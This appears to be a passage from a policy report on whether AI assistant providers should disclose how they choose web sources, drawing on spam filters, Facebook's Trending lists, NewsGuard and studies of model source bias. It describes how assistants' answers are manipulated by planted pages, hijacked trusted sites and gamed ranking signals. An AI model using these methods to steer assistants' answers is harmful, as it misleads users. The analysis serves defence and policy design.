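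In February 2026, a BBC journalist showed how little effort it takes to manipulate AI answers on a topic with few other sources. The journalist used a personal website to publish an invented ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating it. *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* (Ticong, 2026) links the BBC's investigation to Google's efforts against manipulation that spring.

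People can sometimes manipulate an assistant's answers without knowing its source policy. When only one page answers a question, an assistant that always gives an answer will probably use that page, whatever weights the provider gives to other sites. Keeping those weights secret doesn't protect such questions. A provider could do more by having the assistant say it found only one source, or decline to answer.

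Publishing a blocklist would also make little difference to the Pravda network. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM publicly identified 193 of the network's sites, and the network continued to add more. Its operators can already see which of their sites assistants cite. Publishing the list would let outsiders point out sites the provider had missed, which would be more useful than hiding information the operators could easily find.

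### AI-generated sources

Language models have made it much cheaper to fill the web with pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, examined how many of these pages reach users. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary websites, and the assistants cited 26,266 different pages. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing, flagged 3,056 (about 16%) of the 19,154 pages whose text could be extracted.

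Pangram flagged 27.8% of the pages Copilot cited, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. All four answered the same questions, so the differences must come largely from how they search and choose pages.

The detector made no errors on a sample of 200 texts written by people before ChatGPT existed. It missed nearly a third of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, so the real share may be higher than 16%. But a flagged page isn't necessarily wrong, since the audit didn't check accuracy, and its author may not have meant to influence an assistant. Some of the pages were on reputable sites, including PubMed Central, the US government's archive of research papers.

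The distribution of the flagged pages is more relevant to disclosure. The 25 most-cited sites received 23.8% of all citations but had only 2.9% of the flagged pages. The remaining 97% were spread over roughly 1,700 other sites, about two thirds of which had only one flagged page.

An allowlist of those 25 sites would have removed nearly all the flagged pages, along with about three quarters of the citations. It would have excluded the maternity charity as well as the content farms. A provider that wants to include small sites has to judge pages it knows little about, and signals that are easy to produce matter most in those judgments. If it judged unfamiliar sites mainly by features such as an author's name and a list of references, publishing this would help someone generate thousands of pages with those features.

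### Google's spam policy

Google's public spam policy already describes at length the methods it regards as manipulation, and on 15 May 2026 Google extended it to AI answers. According to Search Engine Land, the old text defined spam as an attempt to deceive users or manipulate search systems into "ranking content highly". The definition now also covers "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Sites that break the policy may rank lower or disappear from the results.

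The change added no new prohibitions. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) quotes Google as saying it wanted to clarify that the policies apply to all of Google Search. The existing rules forbid, for example, showing search engines a different page from the one people see, hiding text from readers and generating large numbers of pages that add nothing useful. Google gives examples of each but doesn't reveal how it detects them. It reserves the right to act against spam that the policy doesn't mention.

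Google's published policy shows manipulators which methods it considers worth banning. Google evidently believes this does less harm than leaving honest site owners to guess what is allowed. It has also published its rater guidelines, which describe good pages in far more detail, and its search engine still works. Both cases support publishing criteria, but they don't show what would happen if Google published its detection signals or exact weights.

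A published prohibition also works only as well as it is enforced. PPC Land reports that in May 2025 search marketers noticed companies ranking themselves first in articles on their own websites, and AI Overviews then citing those articles as evidence. Lily Ray, a search marketing executive, called the tactic "remarkably simple". Google did not explicitly apply its policy to AI answers until a year later. It began manually enforcing an earlier rule against exploiting a site's reputation two months after announcing it, and automated detection took longer.

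Some of the boundaries remain unclear. In May 2026 Google also warned against buying mentions to influence AI answers, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Ray asked whether a similar warning about "inauthentic mentions" covers companies that agree to mention each other. A more precise rule would help honest companies comply, but it would also show dishonest ones exactly what they could get away with.

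Google's penalties may also protect other assistants. Resoneo's evidence suggests that ChatGPT often uses scraped Google results, and a page that Google has removed won't appear in those results. ChatGPT could still find the page through OpenAI's own index.

### Public filters that work under attack

Email and advertising filters have long used rules that their opponents can read. EasyList, the best-known ad-blocking list, is a public text file that volunteers maintain and millions of browsers use. Advertisers can look up the rule that blocks them and change their addresses to avoid it. *Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2020) documented several such evasions and found that about 90% of the list's blocking rules brought no benefit in ordinary browsing. The list remains useful because volunteers keep adding rules as advertisers find ways around old ones.

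Spamhaus, an organisation that lists sources of junk email, lets anyone check whether an address is on its blocklists. A spammer who finds a match can move to another address, but this disclosure does little harm because mail systems treat addresses with no history as suspicious, and building a good reputation takes time.

SpamAssassin, a free email filter, goes further and publishes its weights. Each test adds or subtracts points, and by default a message with five points or more counts as spam. Spammers can run a draft through the program and edit it until it passes. Administrators compensate with tests that consult blocklists and with a component that learns from their own organisation's mail, which spammers can't see.

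Reddit once published the code that ran its site but kept one part secret so that automated accounts couldn't use the rest to manipulate votes, according to a passage that Cofone and Strandburg quote. An AI provider could likewise publish most of its source policy and keep its spam detection methods secret.

These examples show that not every filter depends on secrecy, but filtering is harder for assistants. People can recognize and report an advertisement or junk email that gets past a filter, but they may never find out that a statement they read about sertraline was false, so the provider has less chance to correct its rules. An assistant also writes one answer from a few pages, so a single planted page can do more harm than a single junk email in an inbox.

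### Which disclosures help manipulators most

Source policies contain several kinds of information, and some are much more useful to a manipulator than others.

| The provider publishes | A manipulator learns | Cost of using it |
|---|---|---|
| A blocklist | Which of its sites to abandon | The price of a new site and the time it takes to become trusted |
| A criterion | What a page should appear to have | Low for anything the page says about itself, higher for independent reputation |
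| An exact weight | How much of a signal is enough | As for the criterion, but with less wasted effort |
| An allowlist | Which sites to get onto | High for an agency's own pages, low for a site where anyone can post |

A blocklist is the least dangerous thing to publish if new sites start with little trust, as new email addresses do. If a new domain is immediately as likely to appear as an old one, publishing the list will help the owners of blocked sites replace them sooner, but the list wasn't giving much protection anyway. A company named on the list might also sue, as Google warned the CMA.

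Criteria vary more in how easily they can be manipulated once disclosed. If people know that an assistant prefers recently dated pages, they have a reason to change the dates on their own. Disclosing a preference for official sources on drug safety is safer, because a supplement seller can't easily fake being one. A provider could therefore publish the criteria that people can meet only by improving their pages or reputation, and withhold the shortcuts it uses to estimate whether a page meets them. The British rule for Google makes a similar distinction.

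Exact weights would help manipulators most, because they could calculate the least effort needed to pass. Honest publishers would benefit less, but researchers need the weights to test for favouritism, which is a good reason to show them to inspectors. A provider that published its weights could make them harder to exploit by adding some randomness to its choice of sources. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) suggests that randomness could make systems more resistant to gaming without making them less accurate. Assistants already vary their sources between runs, but nobody has shown that this protects them.

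Disclosing an allowlist creates a different risk, because attackers can then see which sites are worth breaking into, buying or writing for. Google's spam policy describes all three tactics. Hackers add pages to other people's sites, sometimes in ways the owners can't see. Companies buy expired web addresses and put new content on them, such as commercial medical products on a site that used to belong to a medical charity. Others pay a respected site to host their material, such as a page about the best casinos on a medical site. In May 2026, Search Engine Roundtable linked to a Stanford Daily report that search spammers had targeted parts of Stanford University's website.

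Google says it generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its site, so a poor page on a good site can get more trust than it deserves. An allowlist of whole sites depends on the same presumption, which is least reliable for sites with many contributors, such as PubMed and Reddit.

Publishing a list of trusted sites is riskier when attackers could not have guessed which sites are on it. Attackers already assume that assistants trust the World Health Organization and Stanford, so naming them adds almost no risk. Naming 5,000 small charities and local clinics would be more dangerous, because many have weak security and attackers would not otherwise know which ones to target. A provider could reduce the danger by checking each page and removing a site from the list when its ownership changes.

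Publication can also help with those checks. When a small charity that advises on medicines in pregnancy closes and somebody else buys its web address, its former staff may be the first to notice. They can warn an AI provider only if they know that its assistant still treats the address as a trusted source on the subject.

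## Do published source lists invite political and commercial pressure?

People other than spammers could also misuse a published source list. A senator could cite it as proof of political bias, an advertiser could object to a site on it, and a newspaper with a poor rating could sue. News aggregators, which collect stories from many outlets, faced these pressures long before AI assistants did. Facebook published its source lists during a political dispute in May 2016 and announced eleven days later that it would stop using them. By September, Facebook was promoting false stories in the feature that had relied on the lists.

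### Facebook's three lists

Trending Topics, which Facebook launched in 2014, was a short list of subjects beside each user's news feed. Software looked for subjects that people had suddenly begun to mention, and a team of contract workers decided which ones to accept and wrote a description of each. In May 2016 the technology site Gizmodo reported claims by former team members that Trending routinely left out popular conservative subjects and that they had been told to add some stories by hand. Facebook denied suppressing political views. John Thune, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded answers by 24 May, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook tweaks ‘Trending Topics’ policy*.

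On 12 May Facebook released the team's 28-page guidelines, hours after someone had leaked them to The Guardian, as Maisto (2016) reported in *Facebook Shares Trending Guidelines, Amid Reports of Bias*. A Facebook vice president, Justin Osofsky, in *Information About Trending Topics*, described three lists of outside sites:

- Software monitored a list of news feeds so that it could spot breaking stories quickly.
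- Reviewers used a list of more than 1,000 outlets to confirm facts. At least three of them had to have reported the information in a topic's description.
- Reviewers used a list of ten major outlets to judge importance. If most or all of the ten were covering a story, Facebook could show it to more people.

The list of 1,000 outlets was an allowlist, because no other outlet counted as confirmation, and the list of ten was part of a weighting policy. Trusted Reviews' *Facebook trending topics have human editors working off 10 sources* quotes the leaked instruction that a "National Story" had to lead at least five of the ten sites, which included BBC News, Fox News and The New York Times. MPR News' *Amid allegations of bias, Facebook explains how 'Trending Topics' works* (2016) pointed out that Facebook did not explain how its software worked.

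Critics used the lists almost at once. In *Facebook’s List of Authorized News Sites Includes Communist State-Run Media, The Onion*, the conservative Washington Free Beacon went through Facebook's list of 1,000 outlets and found Russian and Chinese state media, a satirical newspaper, many left-leaning magazines and BettyCrocker.com, a baking site. It also acknowledged that the list included Breitbart, the Daily Caller and other conservative sites, and disclosed that it was not on the list itself.

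A Facebook spokesperson replied that one source was never enough to confirm a story. But the list had more than three Russian and Chinese state outlets, so they could have confirmed one another's stories. Outsiders found this flaw because they could read the list. Facebook could have fixed it by requiring the three confirming outlets to be independent of each other.

### Facebook drops the lists

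Facebook told Thune on 23 May that it would stop using all three lists. In *Response to Chairman John Thune’s letter on Trending Topics*, its general counsel, Colin Stretch (2016), reported that an internal investigation had found no systematic bias and that reviewers had approved conservative and liberal topics at virtually identical rates. But he could not rule out isolated misconduct or unintentional bias.

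The Hill's *Facebook* quotes a rule, abandoned almost a year earlier, that kept a topic from trending unless one of its first 12 posts came from a news organisation, a primary source or a verified account. Facebook's Stretch conceded that the rule might have delayed topics that major outlets were not covering. A story that began on a small conservative site could therefore have trended late even if every reviewer was impartial.

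Thune sounded fairly satisfied with Facebook's answer, according to Next TV's *Facebook to Adjust 'Trending Topics'*. He had objected that Facebook described Trending as the work of an objective algorithm when people were making many of the decisions. Facebook might have avoided that complaint by publishing an accurate description in 2014. Thune had never argued that Facebook must be neutral, and he wrote in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations* that "private companies are fully entitled to espouse their own views".

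### The editors leave

On 26 August Facebook dismissed the contract editors and gave their checking work to engineers. Quartz's *Facebook is trying to get rid of bias in Trending news* reported 15 to 18 editors, while Lichterman (2016), in Nieman Lab, reported 26. Facebook said in *Search FYI* that it had always hoped to automate Trending to cover more topics and countries, and that it was doing so sooner because of feedback it had received that year. It said its staff would now make fewer individual decisions.

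Facebook also lowered the standard for accepting a topic. According to *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors*, a Washington Post investigation republished by the Daily Herald, the editors had been expected to verify each topic independently. The engineers who replaced them had to accept any topic with three recent articles from any source, or with one recent article and five related posts. The editors could also reject a biased or irrelevant article that the software had chosen to illustrate a topic, but the engineers did not check individual articles.

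Within three days, Facebook had promoted a false report that Fox News had fired the presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. It apologised on 29 August, Poynter (2016) reported, but a nearly identical story was spreading on Facebook again by 10 September. Facebook said the topic had qualified because enough articles mentioned it.

The Post then logged the stories that trended on four accounts during working hours from 31 August to 22 September. It found five fake stories and three that were profoundly inaccurate. One, from a satirical site, described magical features of the new iPhone, and another claimed the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a controlled demolition. The Post probably missed others, since Facebook showed different topics to different users.

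In January 2017, Facebook announced in *Continuing Our Updates to Trending* (Cathcart, 2017) that its software would consider how many publishers were covering a topic, which might help keep out hoaxes. This partly restored the old requirement for confirmation, but without a list of approved outlets. Facebook closed Trending in 2018.

### Did publication cause the trouble?

The dates only partly support the idea that criticism of the published lists led Facebook to drop them, which then let hoaxes spread. Gizmodo's reports, Thune's letter and the leak all came before publication, so the published lists can't have caused the original pressure. They did give critics new material, but Facebook was also answering a powerful senator when it dropped them. Fortune's *Facebook Says No Evidence of Political Bias In 'Trending Topics'* (2016) says that his letter prompted the internal investigation.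 Stretch presented the change as one of several ways to reduce the risks of human judgment and did not mention the criticism of particular outlets.

There is even less evidence that losing the lists led to the hoaxes. The editors worked without them for three months, and then Facebook replaced the editors and relaxed the rules at the same time. The Post has no comparable count of false stories from June or July, or from before May. The relaxed rules were probably the main cause, because a hoax can easily collect three articles if any website counts. The Megyn Kelly story would probably have failed the old test, which required three outlets from the list of 1,000, even though that list included The Onion.

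The case is better evidence of how a company may react when its written rules become controversial. Facebook replaced lists that anyone could criticise with software that, according to Lichterman, few if any outsiders understood. An AI provider could similarly delete its medical allowlist and rely on what the model learned in training to select sites. The provider would have less to disclose and critics would have no document to quote, but the assistant might still favour the same sites.

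### What news aggregators publish now

Google News, Apple News and Microsoft's MSN all give outlets some information about how to take part. None publishes a complete list of outlets with their weights, or a list of those it has removed.

| Service | Admission | Ranking | Removal and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | Considers sites automatically if they follow its published content policies | Names factors such as relevance, prominence, authoritativeness, freshness and location, without weights | Notifies owners of manual penalties through its tool for site owners, where they can request a review |
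| Apple News | Publishers apply for a channel, and Apple reviews the application | Editors choose the top stories, and software personalises much of the rest | Can remove articles or channels under its terms for publishers |
| MSN | Publishers join as partners | Personalises the feed, without publishing weights | Can reject articles or suspend partners that break its content rules |

Anyone can search Apple News for an outlet's channel, and MSN names the partner that supplied each article, so a published list of admitted outlets would add little. It would be much more useful to describe how editors and software choose the most prominent stories. Google's system is closer to an AI assistant's, because an outlet can meet the published policies and still not know whether Google has accepted it.

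### Google's news blocklist

In April 2019 the Daily Caller published leaked Google documents about a file called `deceptive_news_blacklist_domains.txt`. According to the Washington Examiner's *Google manually blacklisting right-wing sites, leaked documents show*, Google intended to use the file to keep sites out of its news products and special search features, such as "top news". The sites would keep their places in ordinary search results.

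The American Spectator, a conservative magazine on the list, reproduced the procedure. Staff put a site on a watchlist and reviewed it by hand. If they decided it had broken Google's policy on misrepresentation or its "Good Neighbor Policy", another team added the site to the file.

Most of the names made public were conservative sites, including Gateway Pundit and Conservative Tribune. But The Western Journal's *Google Quietly Pushes Publishers Out of Google News* quotes a source at the Daily Caller who said that the list also included other sites and that conservative ones might not be the majority. Without the full list and the reasons for each entry, readers could not tell whether Google had treated conservatives more harshly or whether conservative journalists had picked out the names that interested them.

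Google replied that it does not manually determine the order of search results, and referred to its published policies for Google News. The reply is consistent with the leaked documents, since excluding a site from a news feature doesn't change its position in the ordinary results. But a reader who relied on the statement about ordering would not have guessed that staff were choosing sites to exclude.

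The Western Journal, which owns Conservative Tribune, says that its articles disappeared from its Google News page without warning in October 2018. It says it asked Google about them forty times over four months. Google replied nine times that it was investigating and once that tags in the articles had prevented it from indexing them. This is only the publication's account, and Google may have had good reasons to remove the site, but if so, it could have given them in its first reply.

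That November The Wall Street Journal reported that Google kept blacklists despite denying it publicly, and that it had once changed its algorithm to help eBay, a major advertiser. Barry Schwartz, a search journalist, rejected most of the report in Search Engine Land's *Misquoted and misunderstood*. He wrote that the evidence for blacklists depended on anonymous sources and that he had never seen proof of them. But the Daily Caller's documents had been public for seven months. He was more persuasive about eBay, because it had lost rankings in several Google updates and had stopped advertising with Google more than once.

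Rand Fishkin, the search expert who later publicised the leak of Google's documentation, thought Google was right to exclude conspiracy sites from its news results and could not see why the Journal counted this against it. If Google had published the names of the excluded sites and its reasons, it could have made that argument itself.

### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

The best evidence that openly judging news outlets attracts government pressure is the case of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. Advertisers use its ratings to decide where to advertise. NewsGuard says its criteria are transparent and apolitical, but prominent Republicans accuse it of favouring left-leaning outlets.

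U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that in November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, soon to be chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), accused NewsGuard of leading "collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative and independent media. In May 2025, under his leadership, the FTC demanded records of NewsGuard's ratings, methods and communications going back to 2018. That September, it approved the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on a condition that effectively stopped Omnicom from using NewsGuard.

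When NewsGuard sued in February 2026, it quoted a Supreme Court opinion that the government has no business deciding the right balance of private expression (NewsGuard, 2026). Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), which is openly hostile to the FTC, traces the agency's campaign against NewsGuard to a complaint by Newsmax, a conservative broadcaster, about its rating.

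The FTC says it is enforcing competition law. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson said the agency was investigating whether companies had colluded to withhold advertising from publishers. Such an agreement among competitors could be illegal even if every rating was fair. Foretek (2026) reported in *FTC Blasts NewsGuard's Bid To Block Investigation* that the FTC also accused NewsGuard of mischaracterising Ferguson's remarks.

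In April 2026 the FTC withdrew its demand after a settlement with three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. The settlement bars them from directing advertisers' money according to an outlet's "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the advertiser explicitly asks. The FTC got most of what its critics say it wanted without a court deciding whether NewsGuard's ratings were biased. The case suggests that a government could influence an AI assistant indirectly, by pressing the companies that supply its ratings or buy its services.

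A federal judge refused to block the FTC's measures because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and its lawyer argued the case on 6 October, according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reported that the judges questioned him about what harm the FTC had caused. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

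The FTC made a similar demand of Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media. A judge blocked that investigation, finding that it probably violated the First Amendment, and the same appeals court voted 2–1 to keep her order in place, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On FTC Probe Of Media Matters*. American law may therefore protect an AI provider's choice of sources, but the protection can be slow and expensive. NewsGuard had produced more than 41,000 pages of documents before it sued.

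NewsGuard's openness made it an easier target, because outlets could see their ratings and complain to officials. But the FTC also demanded records that NewsGuard had never published, so it could have demanded the ratings even if they had been secret. The FTC made a similar demand of Media Matters, which didn't sell ratings of news sites.

The dispute also shows a weakness in confidential inspection. If only a regulator can read a provider's source policy, that regulator may also want the policy changed, and the public would not see what changed. Formal independence doesn't remove this danger, since Congress designed the FTC as an independent agency. Requiring inspectors to publish any request to alter the policy would make inspection harder to misuse than if it were entirely private.

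### Pressure without a published list

Politicians can complain about a service's choices without seeing its rules. In August 2018 Donald Trump accused Google of rigging its results for "Trump News" and asked whether this was illegal. KQED reported that he claimed, without evidence, that 96% of the results came from "National Left-Wing Media". Fox News was among the top results in a search for "Trump" later that day.

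Officials have pressed technology companies over alleged political bias without needing a published source list. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general demanded internal documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. In February 2026 Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to Apple's chief executive about claims that Apple News favoured left-leaning outlets. In both cases critics had counted or quoted what users could see.

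Publishing a fair list could make it easier for a provider to answer claims of bias. Facebook's list included Breitbart and Fox News, which made it harder to argue that the company had shut conservatives out. Disclosure would also make an unfair list harder to defend, which is one of its purposes.

When officials complain in public, other people can at least judge the complaint. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told a congressional committee that senior Biden administration officials had repeatedly pressed Facebook in 2021 to remove posts about Covid, including humour and satire. Facebook's users learned this from him three years after it happened. The pressure concerned posts, not source lists, but an official could ask an AI provider just as quietly to give a newspaper less weight. The public might never find out unless the instruction happened to appear in the model's output, as Grok's instruction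 about Musk and Trump did.

Commercial pressure works in similar ways. Outlets across the political spectrum have sued NewsGuard over its public ratings. Under a secret policy, a large publisher could ask for a higher weight as part of a licensing deal. No one has shown this has happened, but the argument about eBay has lasted for years partly because only Google can check.

Providers could expose some of this pressure without publishing their lists. Since 2010, Google has reported how many requests it receives from governments to remove content. An AI company could do the same for requests to add, remove or reweight a source, stating who asked, why, and what the company did. Officials who expected their requests to become public would probably make fewer improper ones. The reports would not include informal hints or changes that staff made because they anticipated a complaint.

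### China's list of approved sources

In October 2021 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a list of 1,358 organisations whose news other websites and apps may republish. The list was about four times as long as the previous one and consisted largely of state media, party newspapers and government bodies. It omitted Caixin, a financial news group known for its investigations, which had been on the previous list.

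Publishing the list makes this control easier, because an editor at a Chinese news app can look up whether a source is safe and the regulator doesn't have to review every article in advance. Publication also let journalists notice that Caixin had been dropped, which would have been hard to establish from a secret list, but their noticing gave Caixin no way to reverse the omission.

A government-written source list is dangerous because the government can punish those who ignore it. If OpenAI published a list of its preferred news sources, Google could still use a different one and users could switch assistants. That freedom could shrink if a government made one company's list a legal standard, for example by requiring every assistant in public schools to use it. A provider that publishes a list should therefore also say who wrote it and whether any authority required or approved the entries.

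### Lessons for an assistant that gives one answer

The experience of aggregators applies only partly to AI assistants. Facebook could publish all the outlets that counted as confirmation because there were only about a thousand. An assistant that searches the whole web might have special rules for fifty medical sites and three hundred spam sites, and none for the millions of others. Critics would still count the left-leaning and right-leaning outlets on its lists, as the Free Beacon did, and might treat an outlet's absence as a judgment against it. The provider would have to explain prominently that most sites it uses are on neither list.

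A news aggregator such as Google News shows several headlines together, so a reader who distrusts CNN can choose Fox News. An AI assistant combines its sources into one answer, and audits suggest that it draws on fewer outlets than Google News does. A place on its source list is therefore worth more to a publisher, and politicians have more reason to fight over it. On contested subjects, a provider could relieve some of that pressure by attributing claims to named outlets and including more than one view, instead of seeking a single list that satisfies everyone.

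Political pressure can still affect an assistant's medical answers when its allowlist contains only official bodies, because governments can change what those bodies publish. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), one of the allowed sites in OpenAI's sample code, rewrote its page on vaccines and autism. The agency now described the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as not based on evidence, contradicting the major American medical associations. An assistant that trusted the CDC by default could have repeated the new text without any official contacting its provider.

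Antidepressants in pregnancy have become a political subject too. In July 2025 the FDA held a panel at which most of the speakers emphasised the risks, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists called the panel unbalanced. Doctors who knew that an assistant relied mainly on American agencies could warn its provider to consult others. The provider might adopt Facebook's requirement for three confirming sources and correct its flaw by asking that they come from health bodies that answer to different governments.

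## Can a published document describe the system accurately?

Senator John Thune complained, among other things, that Facebook had described Trending Topics inaccurately. An AI provider that published its source policy could unintentionally do the same. The assistant's choice of pages depends partly on preferences the model learned in training and partly on the rules of the company that supplies the search results, and the provider may not fully understand either.

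AI companies already try to describe complicated systems in public documents. The best-known kind is the model card, which a company releases with a new model to explain what the model is for and how well it works.

### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in their 2019 paper *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted developers to publish this one- to two-page document with each model so that people would not use the model for tasks it did badly. They suggested nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

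"Factors" are the groups and conditions that might affect how well a model works. One of Mitchell's examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. Its card gave error rates by age and gender, because a single average could have hidden poor results for one group.

A provider could describe its assistant's sources in the same way. For example, it could report how often the assistant cites official health bodies when people ask about medicines, with separate figures for each language and type of account. The provider could measure this accurately even if it couldn't explain why the assistant cites those sources as often as it does.

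Cards have since become much longer. Companies now publish "system cards", which also cover a model's safeguards and how it behaves when it can use tools. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages. Google's cards for its Gemini models are much shorter and follow Mitchell's headings more closely.

Much of the added length concerns safety. In introducing the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists its topics as capabilities, cybersecurity, alignment, the model's welfare, users' experiences and tests related to Anthropic's safety policies. The list does not include how Claude chooses web sources. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It names ClaudeBot as its crawler, but Claude's search uses a separate crawler,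 Claude-SearchBot.

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra discusses browsing as a security matter. It reports that the model resists prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in web pages or other material) much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. In its overview of the same tests, OpenAI adds that the new model is less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data. These results are important, but a model that ignores malicious instructions on a page about sertraline could still prefer one health website to another for no good reason.

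System cards are also poorly suited to a source policy. A company writes a system card when it releases a model, but it can change its search supplier or blocklist the following week. The same model may also use different indexes in different products, as OpenAI's models do for its business and healthcare customers. A source policy therefore needs a separate document with its own dates.

### What the transparency index measures

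Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities score AI companies each year on how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked 13 companies against 100 indicators, each worth one point if the company has published a particular piece of information. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were in a middle group that averaged 36.

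The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and some of the old ones had become stricter.

None of the 100 indicators covers the websites an assistant retrieves, excludes or favours. Three come close:

- The crawling indicator covers the name of the crawler that gathers training data and how sites can refuse it.
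- The system prompt indicator requires the default prompt for at least one product or channel. A company could earn this point with a prompt for chats that have web search turned off.
- The change log indicator covers changes to the model, which may stay the same while the search system changes.

The index doesn't measure whether a company discloses how it chooses sources. A company could therefore score 100 without disclosing anything about this, and a low score doesn't show that a company is hiding it.

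The index's method would still suit source policies. Two people independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time, so specific questions about disclosure can produce fairly consistent answers. Asking companies about their draft scores also helped. They clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 indicators each, and their final scores were on average 9.71 points higher. But the index measures whether a company has disclosed something, so a company can earn a point for a statement that later turns out to be wrong.

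### The EU's list of training websites

European law comes closer to requiring a list of websites, though only for training. Under the AI Act, companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of the models' training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission wants the summaries to help copyright holders find out what companies used and enforce their rights, according to its *General FAQ*.

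In one box on the form, the company lists the most relevant domains from which it collected pages. The list could be very long because, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, companies should include the top 10% of domains, ranked by how much content they took from each.

In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI filled in this box with categories and named no domains. The categories include "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories", legal and government resources, and "region-specific portals". A hospital could not tell from this list whether OpenAI had used its leaflets.

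Other companies have done much the same. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, AIAL, an AI accountability research group at Trinity College Dublin, reviewed the summaries then available and found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version, so nobody could look up which pages were in it. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra has the same gap.

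Part of the problem may be the wording of the rule. Soon after the Commission published the form, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was unclear whether companies should work out the top 10% separately for text, images and other types of content or for all of them together. It was also unclear how they should measure size. Bertuzzi warned that this vagueness could encourage companies to disclose less. But the vagueness doesn't explain why a company would name no sites at all, since any reading of "top 10%" would produce some names.

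Even a full list would reveal little about retrieval. The duty covers only content used for training, and OpenAI's summary names only its training crawler, GPTBot. That crawling ended in about May 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, but ChatGPT can retrieve a page published today. The ranking would also mislead anyone looking for the sites that matter most in answers. An assistant might often cite a national health service's one short page on sertraline, while a huge patent archive contributes far more text to training and almost never appears in answers.

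OpenAI's summary does contain two details that would be useful in a source policy. First, OpenAI uses the US Trade Representative's list of markets notorious for counterfeiting and piracy to help decide which sites to exclude from training. The list is public, but OpenAI uses it only "as a signal" and doesn't say which sites it removed. Second, OpenAI says its partnerships may include rights to display partners' content to users, access to nonpublic material, or both. A publisher would need to know which of these a contract covers, because only display rights directly affect what ChatGPT shows in its answers.

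### Preferences that nobody wrote down

Even if a provider published every list, weight and instruction it had, the document could be a poor guide to which pages the assistant uses, because the model itself may be biased toward certain pages. Three sets of experiments published in 2026 measured such biases.

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but were attributed to different outlets. The models had to choose the story with the higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the text would choose each outlet about equally often. Several of the larger models instead strongly preferred some outlets, and these preferences were similar across models from different companies. Smaller models had weaker preferences.

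Some of the preferences were sensible. When choosing between research papers, the models picked those attributed to the New England Journal of Medicine 96% of the time for health topics, but only 19% of the time for computer vision. Other preferences look like errors. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its ordinary name, but 53% of the time under its X handle. If a provider wrote "our model trusts AP Fact Check," the statement would be right for the ordinary name but nearly wrong for the handle.

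The team then used real articles about 3,855 news events, with three articles per event: one from a left-leaning outlet, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. Switching the outlets' names among the articles noticeably changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any source had little effect, and sometimes made them favour left-leaning and centrist outlets more.

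Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed real reputations altogether. They gave 13 models two conflicting facts about an invented person, place or thing, and attributed each fact to an invented source. They measured a model's preference as

P(A with sources named) − P(A with no sources named),

where P(A) is the probability the model gives to the first of the two answers. For example, if a model gives answer A a 50% chance when it sees no sources, and 65% when A comes from a government agency and B from a private individual, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Presenting the facts in both orders cancelled out any tendency to choose whichever came first.

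Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to individuals and social media users. But repeating a claim from a less trusted source could reverse the preference. The statement "The model prefers official sources" might therefore be true when one agency contradicts one forum post but false when that post appears three times.

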